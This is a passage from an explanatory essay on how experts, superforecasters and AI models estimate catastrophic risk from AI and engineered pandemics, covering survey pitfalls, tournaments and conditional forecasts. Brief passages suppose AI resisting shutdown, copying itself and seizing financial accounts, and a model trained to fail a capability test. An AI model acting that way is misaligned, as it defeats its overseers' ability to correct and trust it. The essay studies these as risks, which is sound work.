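Someone who puts the chance of disaster at 0.1% is unlikely to build a career on preventing it or to be invited to such a summit, a skew the organisers acknowledged. The attendees' 25% estimate therefore doesn't represent the opinion of AI experts in general. It may still be right, since people who have spent years on an argument may understand it better than a professor who meets it in a survey.

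Profession seems to matter much less. In LEAP's first three surveys, the Institute compared computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists with one another. It found a statistically significant difference in 32 of 408 comparisons, or about 8%, which is not far above the 5% expected by chance. Those questions were about AI progress, so the result may not apply to estimates of catastrophic risk.

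### Fixing the question

In a public survey that accompanied the 2022 forecasting tournament, people gave far lower estimates of extinction risk when they answered in odds, such as 1 in 1,000, than in percentages. Readers discussing the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* put the difference at a factor of about a million. One reader worried that experts' estimates of a few per cent might also be an artefact of the percentage scale. Another suspected that the difference came from the examples of very unlikely events shown with the question. An Institute employee replied that the size of the effect had surprised the team, but expected it to be smaller among experts and superforecasters, because most of the experts had settled views and superforecasters are used to small probabilities. That is plausible, but even an effect a thousand times smaller would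 change estimates by a factor of a thousand.

Researchers can also misread the answers to their own question. LEAP gave its members three descriptions of AI progress and asked them to predict what percentage of the panel would, in December 2030, choose each one as the closest to reality. The average answer for the "rapid" description was 23%, but the Institute first reported this predicted share of the panel as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

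A predicted share of votes differs from a probability. An election forecaster may expect a candidate to win 55% of the vote and be 90% sure that the candidate wins. Similarly, a LEAP member could be certain that progress will be moderate, but answer 23% because they expect 23% of their colleagues to call it rapid. Another member could also answer 23% because they see a 23% chance of progress so rapid that the whole panel recognises it, and expect no votes for it otherwise. The published average doesn't show which of these views members hold.

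A smaller problem was that the closest of the three descriptions may still be inaccurate, so even a unanimous vote for "rapid" wouldn't mean that everything in it had happened. After readers raised both problems in November 2025, the Institute kept the same data but made a much weaker claim about the future. The revised report says that the average expert expects 23% of the panel to choose the rapid description.

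### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 and tested whether long discussion brings people's views closer together. Its 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. The Institute recruited the experts through advertising and through organisations and university departments that work on relevant subjects. *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, a call for applicants, invited people to begin by answering questions about their views on existential risk. About 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement in which concern about such risks is common.

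The tournament had four stages. Participants first gave their own forecasts and reasons, then discussed them in teams. Each team wrote up the best case for its median forecast and the case for higher and lower ones. Members could revise their forecasts throughout. The organisers offered money for accuracy and for explanations that persuaded others.

The funders worried that written reasoning about the worst engineered pathogens could spread dangerous ideas, so participants gave probabilities for those only in private surveys before and after the tournament. They did debate a milder event, a pathogen that kills more than 1% of humanity.

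| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters (median) | Experts on that risk (median) | Ratio | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years | 2.13% | 12% | 5.6 | Hadshar |
| AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people | 0.38% | 3% | 7.9 | Hadshar |
| An engineered pathogen kills more than 1% of humanity within five years | 4% | 10.25% | 2.6 | Williams |
| An engineered pathogen kills at least 10% of humanity within five years | 0.8% | 3% | 3.8 | Williams |
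| An engineered pathogen leaves fewer than 5,000 people | 0.01% | 1% | 100 | Williams |

The median expert gave a 20% chance of catastrophe and a 6% chance of extinction by 2100 from all causes combined, while the median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. People who were more worried about AI also tended to be more worried about pathogens and nuclear weapons, which suggests that their estimates reflected a general outlook as well as knowledge of each subject.

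The teams' arguments about AI help explain why superforecasters thought extinction so much less likely than catastrophe. Some participants pointed out that millions of people live in very remote places, and that an AI would have little reason to make the great effort needed to kill them. Others answered that an AI might have many methods and would need to succeed only once. Hadshar, who wrote up these results with the Institute, also lists disputes about whether AI would resist shutdown and whether people would give it control of critical systems.

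The biorisk experts' answers are hard to reconcile. Their median forecast for the number of bioweapon attacks killing more than 100,000 people by 2050 was zero, whereas the superforecasters' medians added up to about 0.19 expected attacks. Yet the experts gave a higher probability than the superforecasters that an engineered pathogen would kill a tenth of humanity by 2100. Williams suggests that participants may not have connected their overall estimates to particular routes, or that the experts may have been thinking of a route the questions left out, such as an AI releasing a pathogen by itself. The later deadline may also explain part of the discrepancy.

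Few participants changed their minds during four months of discussion. The groups' median estimates of the risk of extinction from engineered pathogens moved apart between the two surveys, with the superforecasters' falling about tenfold and the experts' rising slightly. But only half of the 14 biorisk experts who answered the first survey answered the second, so the experts' median may have risen because of who dropped out.

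Participants' accounts suggest that the discussion was often thin. One recalled spending about 90 minutes on a first forecast about pandemics, then waiting, often for more than a week, for comments from a mostly anonymous team of a dozen. By then the participant had forgotten the details. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, offer the less flattering explanation that people look for evidence that confirms their view when they are unlikely to be proved wrong soon.

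LEAP later asked its experts about an AI catastrophe of the same size. In 2026, their median estimate of the probability by 2100 was 5%, compared with 12% among the tournament's AI experts in 2022. AI had become far more capable in between, which would normally raise estimates. The most likely reason for the lower figure is that LEAP recruited a broader set of experts, while the tournament's 12% came from only 30 people.

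### Why the two sides differ

In April and May 2023, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* followed up the tournament with a smaller, more intensive adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The sceptical group had nine superforecasters and two experts. The concerned group had 11 experts, recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in effective altruism. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic worked for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31.

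The groups' estimates of the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 started at 25% and 0.10% and ended only slightly closer together, at 20% and 0.12%. Many participants said that the project's arguments weren't what changed their estimates. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to be the cause of the gap.

The participants also searched for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their estimates. Suppose someone puts the risk at 10% and thinks a certain test result has a 50% chance of occurring. They would raise their estimate to 12% if it occurred and lower it to 8% if it didn't. The expected size of the change is two percentage points, and a better crux would produce a larger change. The participants wanted cruxes that would resolve by 2030 so that they could learn something before 2100.

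One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Sceptics who distrusted theoretical arguments would take a real demonstration seriously, and concerned participants would become somewhat less worried if years of progress passed without one. But the Forecasting Research Institute calculated that one of the top cruxes would close only about 5% of the gap, or 1.2 points out of 22.7 for the median pair. Near-term economic effects and many measures of AI progress, which get much of the attention in public debate, were weak cruxes.

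Both groups thought that AI would very probably exceed human performance at more than 95% of economically relevant thinking tasks by 2100 (90% among sceptics, 88% among the concerned), and they disagreed mostly about what would follow. The median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 among the concerned and 2450 among the sceptics. The sceptics gave a 30% chance of severe harm from AI over the next thousand years, including extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being, and the concerned group gave 40%. A sceptic's estimate of 0.12% by 2100 therefore didn't mean that the sceptic thought AI was safe, and many sceptics called their own figures worryingly high.

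The groups also started from different precedents. Sceptics reasoned that the world usually changes slowly, so rapid extinction is unlikely. The concerned group reasoned that more intelligent species have often wiped out less intelligent ones on arrival, as humans did with large mammals on most continents. The concerned group was also more willing to trust arguments with several logical steps.

Readers of the Institute's summary disagreed about how to interpret that last difference. One suggested that people who predict a break with history need a longer argument than people who can point to the historical record. Another agreed but thought this didn't help the concerned side, because long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and an argument that fails to persuade accurate forecasters is probably weak. This is a fair reason to lower a high estimate somewhat, but a less persuasive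 reason to adopt the sceptics' number, since their good records come mostly from short-term questions about politics and economics.

### Scoring questions that won't resolve soon

Forecasting tournaments normally improve predictions by showing people how wrong they were. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) argue in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk because it has "slow accuracy feedback and elusive proxies for long-run outcomes".

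Even waiting until 2100 might do little to show whose forecast was better. The superforecasters gave a 99.62% probability that AI would not cause extinction by then, and the experts gave 97%. If it doesn't, the result would favour the superforecasters by a factor of only about 1.03 (99.62 divided by 97).

For questions with deadlines after 2030, the tournament used reciprocal scoring. Each participant gave a forecast and also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and those whose predictions came closest scored highest. If everyone else is trying to be accurate, working out the right answer should be a good way to predict theirs. But this method rewards knowledge of what others think, so participants gain nothing from knowing something important that nobody else knows, or from being right when everyone else is wrong.

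The people who best predicted others' views, as measured by reciprocal scoring, gave lower probabilities of extinction from AI by 2100. Among AI experts, the median was 0.24% for the top fifth (five people) and 3% for the whole group. Among superforecasters, it was 0.088% for the top fifth and 0.38% for the whole group.

The low estimates deserve more weight if reciprocal scores track accuracy, and Hadshar cites some evidence that these scores do so for short-range questions. But superforecasters scored better than experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, who form a small community and often discuss forecasts together. The two groups were about equally good at predicting experts. Karger and colleagues found that the people most worried about AI also overestimated how worried everyone else was, which would lower their scores whether or not they were right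 about AI.

Another approach is to score forecasters' answers to near-term questions and use the results to decide whom to trust about distant ones. The tournament included dozens of near-term questions, and an early check found the two groups about equally accurate on them, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. The Institute hopes to learn over the coming decades whether accuracy in 2024 correlates with accuracy in 2030 and 2050.

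Near-term questions are more useful if their answers would change estimates of the risk. In one project, researchers interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters and turned the interviews into 75 questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how each answer would change their probability of extinction from AI by 2100. The average question resolving in 2030 was nine times as informative as popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. However, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* shows that even a good question may do little to resolve a disagreement.

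### Reporting the spread

A single figure can hide most of what a panel said. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%. The median was 5% and the mean 16.2%, because a minority of very high answers pulls up a mean but hardly affects a median. Either figure is a correct summary, and a journalist can make the same survey look three times as alarming by choosing the mean. (Researchers have several other ways of combining such answers, with different results.)

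Confidence intervals can also mislead. In the tournament, the upper end of each group's interval for total extinction risk was only two to five times the lower end. These intervals show how precisely the survey estimated each group's median. If many people give similar round numbers near the middle, the interval will be narrow even if the others disagree widely and each person is unsure.

### Asking AI models

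The Forecasting Research Institute launched the *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)*, a dashboard of AI models' forecasts, in September 2026. It uses the four AI models that score highest on a general capability index, with at most one from each model family. The first four were GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.5 Pro, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5. Every week, each model chooses its own web searches, reads the sources and submits probabilities with a short explanation. The Institute publishes the unweighted median of these probabilities (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026).

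That median gives the dashboard's estimates of 0.47% by 2030 and 6% by 2050 for an AI-caused catastrophe. For 2050, Opus 5 gave the lowest estimate, 1.5%, and GPT-6 Astra the highest, 7.5%. The median of four numbers is the average of the middle two, so the other two models must have given estimates between 4.5% and 7.5%. Three of the four estimates were therefore fairly close together and well above the 2% from LEAP's experts.

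The models and the experts disagree mainly about AI. For a catastrophe from any cause by 2050, the models' median was 8.5% and the experts' 4.2%. Subtracting the AI figures leaves about 2.5% and 2.2% for everything else. (Medians don't subtract exactly, so this is only a rough check.)

The Forecasting Research Institute also asked each model to assume that AI capabilities six months later would be at the 75th percentile of its own forecast, which meant faster growth than it considered most likely. Under that assumption, the estimated risk of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42, which would raise 0.47% to about 0.67%.

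One argument for using AI models is that they can answer hundreds of questions and do it again when the news changes, which no human panel would tolerate. The other is their forecasting record. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on its forecasting test. A system from the company Cassi AI ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions from prediction platforms, which often require judgement about one-off events.

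The Institute says its comparison of AI models with superforecasters relies on a statistical extrapolation that gets less reliable with time, because it last collected superforecasters' predictions for the test in 2024. It adds that the results could shift as more questions resolve, and that the margins of error overlap enough that the results support the models matching superforecasters more than beating them. It describes automated forecasting as a supplement to asking people.

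In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected that the superforecasters in the 2024 comparison had worked largely alone, although they do better in teams. It also pointed out that an earlier model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it had been shown, so the model may have done little more than copy them. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the answer, but both objections are reasonable.

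*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) also reports a small gap, using more recent human forecasts. Ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, a lead far too small to rule out chance. The professionals had led by about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. The best AI systems are now roughly as good as very good human forecasters on short-term questions, but nobody has comparable evidence for catastrophes decades away.

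Copying could be a bigger problem for those questions. No reliable market estimate exists for the chance of such a catastrophe, but models can absorb many published estimates in training or find them in a search. Kauk asked 241 language models from 33 developers the question that researchers answered in 2023. The models' median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers lay between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower range than the researchers' 0% to 70%. In 18% of their explanations, the models referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources. Kauk concludes that the answers are unlikely to be independent judgements and probably reflect an average of what people have written, shaped by how developers trained the models.

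So the 241 models' agreement can't be counted as 241 independent opinions. The same applies to the Institute's panel of four models, which came from just two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic. Kauk also found that more expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates. The typical figure rose from 7% for the cheapest to 13.2% for the most expensive. Simple copying wouldn't obviously produce this pattern, which could reflect better understanding or just different training.

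Lorenz and Fritz propose a way to test panels of AI models that estimate quantities nobody can observe. A reliable panel should do well on similar questions with known answers, and its estimates should respond to relevant evidence. Failing either test would disqualify a panel, but passing both wouldn't prove its estimates right. The researchers gave AI models five expert roles and had them predict how often various AI systems succeed at cybersecurity tasks. The two strongest models' predictions correlated with the true rates at 0.91 to 0.98. When the researchers hid the names of the systems and the tests, the predictions became mostly useless, as expected if the models had been using that information.

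The models were overconfident, however. Their plausible ranges contained the true value in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the test. Lorenz and Fritz also repeated three studies that had used human experts, with two rounds of estimates as in the originals. The AI panels agreed with the humans on most quantities. In a ransomware study, a persistent difference came from an ambiguous question and disappeared after the researchers reworded the question and reran it. The largest remaining differences were on open-ended counts and projections far into the future, where the human experts were also least certain.

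## Forecasts of how far one development moves the risk

Conditional forecasts help show how much one development contributes to an estimate of risk. A survey that asks only for the overall risk can't show this. Researchers ask a panel for the risk as things stand, then for the risk assuming that, say, AI has gained a certain ability or governments have passed a certain law. The panel, event, threshold and deadline stay the same, so the two answers are much easier to compare than estimates from separate studies.

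These forecasts make it possible to compare opposing developments directly, because a dangerous capability and a safeguard both appear as changes to the same number. They also let experts stay within their own fields. A virologist who doesn't know how fast AI is improving can still estimate what would follow if AI had a given capability.

Each person's answers have to fit together. Suppose someone thinks that AI will gain the ability with probability *q*. Their overall estimate should then be:

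overall risk = *q* × (risk if AI gains the ability) + (1 − *q*) × (risk if it doesn't)

The overall estimate is a weighted average of the two conditional ones, so it already includes part of the danger from the new ability.

### An AI capability and two safeguards

The 0.3%, 1.25% and 0.4% figures for human-caused epidemics come from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 biorisk study, which collected forecasts from 46 experts and 22 superforecasters. The survey ran from December 2024 to February 2025, according to TIME (2025). The experts included faculty from leading molecular biology laboratories and researchers at biosecurity think tanks, and 27 of the 46 reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology.

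In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, experts and superforecasters estimated the probability of an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They then made new estimates for 13 scenarios about what AI language models might be able to do, based on hypothetical evaluation results from the first quarter of 2026. The median expert's estimate rose from 0.3% to 1.5% in the scenario where AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of hard questions about troubleshooting experiments. Some of the other capabilities produced similar increases, and the superforecasters' results were similar.

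The study calls 0.3% the baseline, but it is an overall estimate, so it includes whatever chance the experts gave AI of passing the test. Someone who held both median views couldn't have put that chance above 20%, because 20% of 1.5% is already 0.3%. If they put it at 10%, the formula gives a risk of 0.17% in the case where AI falls short. The risk with the capability would then be nine times the risk without it, whereas the published figures suggest five. (A group's medians needn't obey the formula exactly, but each member's own answers should.)

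The 1.25% estimate is for the scenario in which AI had enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. Oddly, it is slightly lower than the estimate for AI doing well on a test about such work, even though enabling that many people to do the work sounds far more dangerous. With 46 experts, the difference may be noise. Many of them may also have reacted to both scenarios in the same way, by concluding that AI had become much better at virology than they had assumed. Either way, the study is better evidence that experts expect a severalfold increase in risk than it is of which capability would cause the most harm.

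The forecast fell from 1.25% to 0.4% with two safeguards, defences against jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its restrictions) and compulsory DNA screening. In the Institute's fuller description, the most advanced models must also be proprietary, with their weights kept private, and the screening must be compulsory in major economies generally. A company's defences against jailbreaking don't protect a model that anyone can download and modify. The 0.4% therefore doesn't apply if developers keep publishing the weights of their strongest models, even if other companies guard theirs well.

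Experts disagree widely about the starting level of risk. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues later asked 77 people nearly the same question about 2028, though their definition also allowed for $1 trillion in damage. The median was again 0.3%. A quarter of the answers were at or below 0.005% and a quarter were at or above 1%, so even the middle half of the panel differed by a factor of up to 200, much more than the fivefold effect of the virology test.

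People who disagree about the level of a risk can still agree about what would change it. In the later survey, superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists all gave higher estimates when they assumed novices with AI would do better in the laboratory. The median was 1.3% if half of the novices succeeded at core tasks, close to the 1.25% from the earlier study's scenario about influenza. The two conditions differ, but most participants in the later survey thought success at the core tasks would go with success at the harder task.

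A smaller exercise found a similar increase. Eleven reviewers of GovAI's report on bioterrorism estimated the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker. Their median estimate rose from 0.1% to 0.6% if AI enabled a further 10% of science graduates to make a virus and also helped with planning. This support is weakened because the reviewers had read the author's own estimates before giving theirs. Even so, on some of the questions used to calculate the total, some reviewers' ranges of plausible values didn't overlap.

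The participants may also be unrepresentative of experts in general. *We don't know how concerned experts are about engineered pandemics* reports that the Institute invited about 1,500 experts to the 2025 study and only 46, or 3%, finished. The invitation had warned that the study would take between five and 15 hours. People who give that much time to a survey on AI and epidemics are probably more worried about the subject than their colleagues, which would push the 0.3% up. The effect on the ratio between 0.3% and 1.5% is less clear, although people who already worry about AI may also expect AI to matter more.

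### After AI passed the test early

Most participants expected AI to match the top virologists only after 2030. In April 2025, about two months after the survey closed, the Institute and SecureBio, a pandemic-prevention nonprofit, found that OpenAI's o3 model had already done so. AI had probably also met a second condition, strong performance on long written questions about biological threats. Models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic now outperform human experts on the virology test, according to NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan*.

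Readers could easily infer that the risk is now 1.5%. TIME reported the study under the headline that today's AI could make pandemics five times more likely, and described AI as able to do "the very thing" that forecasters had warned about. Josh Rosenberg, who runs the Institute, said more cautiously that AI capabilities expected soon "could meaningfully increase the risk of a human-caused epidemic".

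The early result is a good reason to think the experts' 0.3% was too low by their own reasoning, because they based it on the mistaken belief that this capability was years away. But the 1.5% was their answer to a hypothetical question about 2028, and they might answer differently now for several reasons.

The date when a model passes the test affects what the result means. An expert who expected AI to reach this level in the 2030s may have pictured it alongside other advances, such as AI that can guide a beginner through months of practical work. If a model passes in 2025 without those advances, the expert could reasonably decide that the test was easier, or less relevant to a real attack, than they had thought. The experts would also have to consider what AI companies and governments had done since the survey, because the scenario specified only the capability and participants had to guess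 at the response.

The later survey gives some evidence that o3's test result did not raise informed opinion to 1.5%. Planning for the survey began in August 2025, four months after the result, and its participants still gave a median of 0.3%. A rise to 1.5% should have shown up in their answers, particularly since the survey's wider definition of a disaster would tend to push estimates up. But the survey used a different panel, and some members may not have known about the result. The change of panel could also hide a real increase, if the new panel would have given less than 0.3% a year earlier.

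Forecasters also don't always change their estimates as much as a conditional forecast might suggest. Parry and colleagues went back to their panel three months later with the results of a laboratory trial in which AI gave novices no statistically significant help. AI did worse than most of the panel had predicted. Of the 65 people who answered again, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The panel thought the risk would be 0.7% if a future trial found that AI made novices five times as likely to succeed.

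TIME reported in July 2025 that the Institute planned to survey the same experts again, which would be the direct way to learn how the virology result affected their estimates. Until it does, the 1.5% figure is the median expert's prediction, made in early 2025, of what they would think in a situation they didn't believe was close.

### Slow and rapid AI progress

The Forecasting Research Institute has applied the same method to the overall speed of AI progress. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, it asked the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) for the probability of an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. Members answered for a slow scenario, in which AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers, and for the rapid scenario described earlier, in which it at least matches the best humans.

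| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Overall estimate | Rapid progress | Rapid divided by slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 0.3% | 1% | 12.5 |
| 2050 | 1% | 2% | 5% | 5 |
| 2100 | 2% | 5% | 10% | 5 |

The Institute summarises these median expert forecasts as a roughly fivefold increase in risk, which is right for 2050 and 2100 but too low for 2030. The ratio between the fast and slow scenarios falls after 2030, probably because they describe AI only as of that year. Even if progress is slow until then, AI may still become dangerous in the 2040s. The absolute gap keeps growing, from about one percentage point in 2030 to four in 2050 and eight in 2100.

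Optimists and pessimists agreed in their written reasons that faster progress raises the risk because it leaves governments and society less time to adapt. Even in the slow scenario, where AI progress disappoints for several years, the median expert saw a substantial risk of 1% by 2050.

Experts expected the pace of AI progress to make much less difference to cybercrime, a more ordinary harm. For 2031, they predicted that losses reported to the FBI would be $46 billion with slow progress and $70 billion with rapid progress, an increase of about half. It makes some sense that the rarer and more extreme harm would depend more on the pace of progress. Criminals can commit fraud with existing tools, but many of the ways AI could kill hundreds of millions of people require abilities it doesn't have in the slow scenario.

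However, the speed of progress is a very broad condition that covers both AI that designs vaccines and AI that helps attackers, so the result is the net effect of everything the experts thought would come with faster progress. The 1.42-fold rise in the AI models' estimate for 2030, on the Institute's automated dashboard, came from a much milder assumption about faster growth. A multiplier depends on how far the scenario departs from what the forecaster already expects, so comparing multipliers across studies is useful only if the scenarios are about equally surprising.

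### With and without new mitigations

The Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues, conducted in late 2025, compared AI risk under business as usual with AI risk if organisations and governments make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to deal with it. Its 272 experts estimated that under business as usual, 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk had at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. With those efforts, they estimated that five would stay above 10% and all 24 would stay above 5%.

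| Kind of risk | No new mitigations | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Centralisation of power | 18% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

These are averages across experts. Environmental harm (12%) and inequality and unemployment (11%) were the other two risks that stayed above 10% with mitigations.

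The estimates are far higher than LEAP's 0.3% by 2030, mainly because 1 million deaths or $100 billion in losses (about a thousandth of the world's yearly output) was enough to count as a catastrophe. MIT's list of the ten areas of harm considered includes privacy, democratic norms and damage to property. Few people would expect inequality to kill a million people by 2030, but it could plausibly do $100 billion in damage or count as an intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation. Saeri and colleagues note that forecasting tournaments, which asked about some 800 million deaths, produced estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% for the same period.

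The count of 18 is also uncertain. The average for false information, one of the five risks that experts rated most severe, was 12.8%, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.9% to 18.1%, so it could easily have fallen on the other side of the threshold. Small changes to the definition of a catastrophe could move other risks across it too. We also can't use the count to work out a precise chance of at least one catastrophe, because nobody asked the experts for that and the risks overlap and tend to occur together. Experts sensibly rated only the risks they knew about, but people often specialise in a risk because they think it's serious, which may have raised the estimates.

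The comparison between the two scenarios avoids some of these problems because the same experts used the same definitions in both. Expected severity fell for every risk. The chances of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities and from weapons and cyberattacks each fell by a little over 40%. This is a large improvement from measures that the scenario describes as cost-effective, but more than half of the risk remains.

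It is harder to say what would produce the improvement. The biorisk study named its safeguards, whereas the Delphi study kept its description short because its designers worried that details such as a share of GDP would sway people. Some experts may have pictured binding international rules and others a few voluntary standards. The largest proportional fall in the table, from 16.6% to 7%, was for competition between developers or states, even though races are notoriously hard to stop. The scenario presumably assumes much of this fall, since competition would already have eased if companies and governments were all making a reasonable effort to address AI's risks.

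### Finding conditions worth asking about

*Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to find conditional questions that matter, since the answers to most possible questions would barely affect anyone's estimate. The 75 questions mentioned earlier came from this interview project. The interviewer first asks for the person's probability of the final outcome, which here was AI leaving fewer than 5,000 people alive by 2100. The person then names events that have at least a 10% chance of happening and would change that probability a lot. The interviewer can take one of those events as given and ask what would matter next. The answers form a branching diagram, with earlier events at the top and a probability of extinction at the end of each branch.

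The researchers scored each resulting question by how much its answer would be expected to move a superforecaster's estimate, as a percentage of the maximum possible. The highest-scoring question was whether AI would cause large-scale deaths by 2050 and the response would be ineffectual. It scored 6.34%, so even its answer would leave nearly all of the uncertainty in place. The best of the popular questions from forecasting platforms scored 0.28%.

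Superforecasters learned most from questions about concrete harm. Experts also valued questions about whether developers had succeeded in aligning advanced AI. This fits the disagreement described earlier, in which sceptics wanted to see real damage before changing their minds. But only eight superforecasters rated most of the questions. The experts were also all highly concerned about AI, while the superforecasters were relatively sceptical, so we can't tell from the study whether the difference comes from their opinions or their professions.

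A two-day workshop in 2023 addressed policy more directly. The forecasting platform Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI, brought together about 20 forecasters and specialists. *AI Risk & Policy Forecasts from Metaculus & FLI's AI Pathways Workshop* (Aldred, 2023) reports their median forecasts. They gave a 90% chance that language-model agents would repeatedly improve the software around them if there were no restrictions on how programs can call on AI models. The chance fell to 67% with those restrictions, and to 60% with export controls on powerful models as well.

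Taken at face value, these numbers can be used to estimate the value of campaigning for a policy that may never pass. Participants gave the restrictions a 7% chance of adoption by 2027. If campaigners raised that to 17%, the chance of self-improving agents would fall by 2.3 percentage points, a tenth of the difference between the forecasts without the restrictions (90%) and with them (67%). The effect on catastrophic risk remains unknown because the workshop didn't estimate how often self-improving agents would lead to catastrophe.

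Another forecast concerned a policy that could both lower and raise the risk. Participants gave a 51% chance that more than ten developers would be at the forefront of AI in 2030, but 68% if governments limited the computing power that developers may use for training. Limits would stop the leaders from pulling ahead, and having more developers at the forefront could intensify competition. The group that discussed this still thought that slower progress would probably lower the risk more than the extra competition would raise it. Only five or six people answered each question on average, and Aldred warns readers not to treat any of these figures as authoritative.

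### Observing a change and causing one

The workshop also illustrated the main problem with conditional forecasts. Participants gave limits on computing power a 10% chance of adoption by 2025 overall, but 30% if a "moderate" AI catastrophe came first. "Moderate" was loosely defined as serious enough for a senior official of a permanent member of the UN Security Council to express concern in public. Participants reasoned that a disaster would frighten governments into acting.

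Suppose such a disaster has a 20% chance of happening, and governments have a 30% chance of adopting limits after a disaster and a 10% chance otherwise. In 100 possible futures, 20 would have a disaster, and six of those would also have limits. Of the 80 without a disaster, eight would have limits. So six of the 14 futures with limits (43%) would have a disaster, compared with 14 of the 86 without limits (16%). A forecaster who learned only that governments had adopted limits should therefore raise their estimate of the chance that a disaster had happened. The estimate rises because disasters make governments more likely to adopt limits, even though adopting limits earlier would not have caused a disaster.

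Statisticians use separate notation to mark the difference. P(catastrophe | X) is the probability of a catastrophe given that X turns out to be true. P(catastrophe | do(X)) is the probability if someone makes X true and changes nothing else directly. The two are equal if whatever brings X about has no other connection with the risk, for example if a coin toss decides whether X happens. Otherwise the conditional forecast mixes the effect of X with the effects of other things that tend to accompany it.

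McCaslin and colleagues chose the questions in their conditional trees because the answers are informative about risk, but preventing an event that signals danger does not necessarily reduce the danger. One highly rated event is that, by 2050, developers have to spend more than $5 million trying to disable an AI that has started seeking power, for instance by taking over financial accounts. People would be right to worry more if this happened. But a law that forbade developers to disable such systems would prevent the event and make everyone less safe.

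The virology test is a similar case. The experts saw AI passing it by early 2026 as a sign of unexpectedly fast progress, which would probably also have improved other biological tools and left governments less time to prepare. Those other changes account for some of the increase from 0.3% to 1.5%. If a company trained its model to fail the test and changed nothing else, the risk would hardly fall. Removing the underlying knowledge might lower the risk, but by less than the forecasts imply if the other changes happened anyway.

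These forecasts could overstate or understate how much a safeguard reduces the risk. Major economies that all require DNA screening probably take biosecurity seriously in other respects, and may have better laboratories, surveillance and policing. In that case, part of the fall from 1.25% to 0.4% would be due to those differences rather than the screening law. But governments might have passed the law because of an attack or a narrow escape. Forecasters who pictured that would have given higher estimates, making the law look less useful than it is.

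LEAP's slow and rapid scenarios need the same care. The slow scenario doesn't specify why progress is slow, so the forecasts don't show that a treaty to slow AI would reduce the chance of catastrophe by 2050 from 5% to 1%. If AI research has run into technical obstacles, nobody can build the dangerous systems, whereas under a treaty somebody might build them in secret. However, countries able to agree on a treaty might also cooperate better on other dangers. The Forecasting Research Institute claims only that its scenarios "partially identify" the additional risk from rapid progress, which in statistics means that they narrow down the answer without determining it exactly.

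Some changes that accompany a development are part of its effect and shouldn't be subtracted from it. LEAP's experts gave roughly a 25% chance that, with rapid AI progress, at least two of the eight democracies among today's ten largest economies will have become authoritarian by 2040. If AI causes this by making surveillance and repression easier, and if authoritarian governments then handle AI more recklessly, the resulting danger is part of the effect of rapid progress. But if weak governments fail both to restrain AI companies and to protect democracy, some of that danger would exist even with slower AI. A single conditional estimate isn't enough to distinguish between these two explanations.

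More specific questions can reduce the problem. A researcher could ask forecasters to estimate the risk if a screening law passes by one vote, with no recent attack and no other new biosecurity measures, and then to estimate it if the law fails by one vote in the same circumstances. Forecasters would not have to guess why the law had passed, though they would still have to imagine the consequences.

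## Models that break a catastrophe into steps

To estimate what a screening law would do, a forecaster has to think through what might happen between the vote and an epidemic, but readers see only a percentage and perhaps a few sentences of explanation. A risk modeller writes this reasoning out by listing the stages that lead to the harm, giving each one a probability, and calculating the overall probability from them. Someone who rejects the answer can then look for the stage they disagree with.

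The simplest models only multiply. If a disaster needs events A, B and C to happen in that order, its probability is:

P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B)

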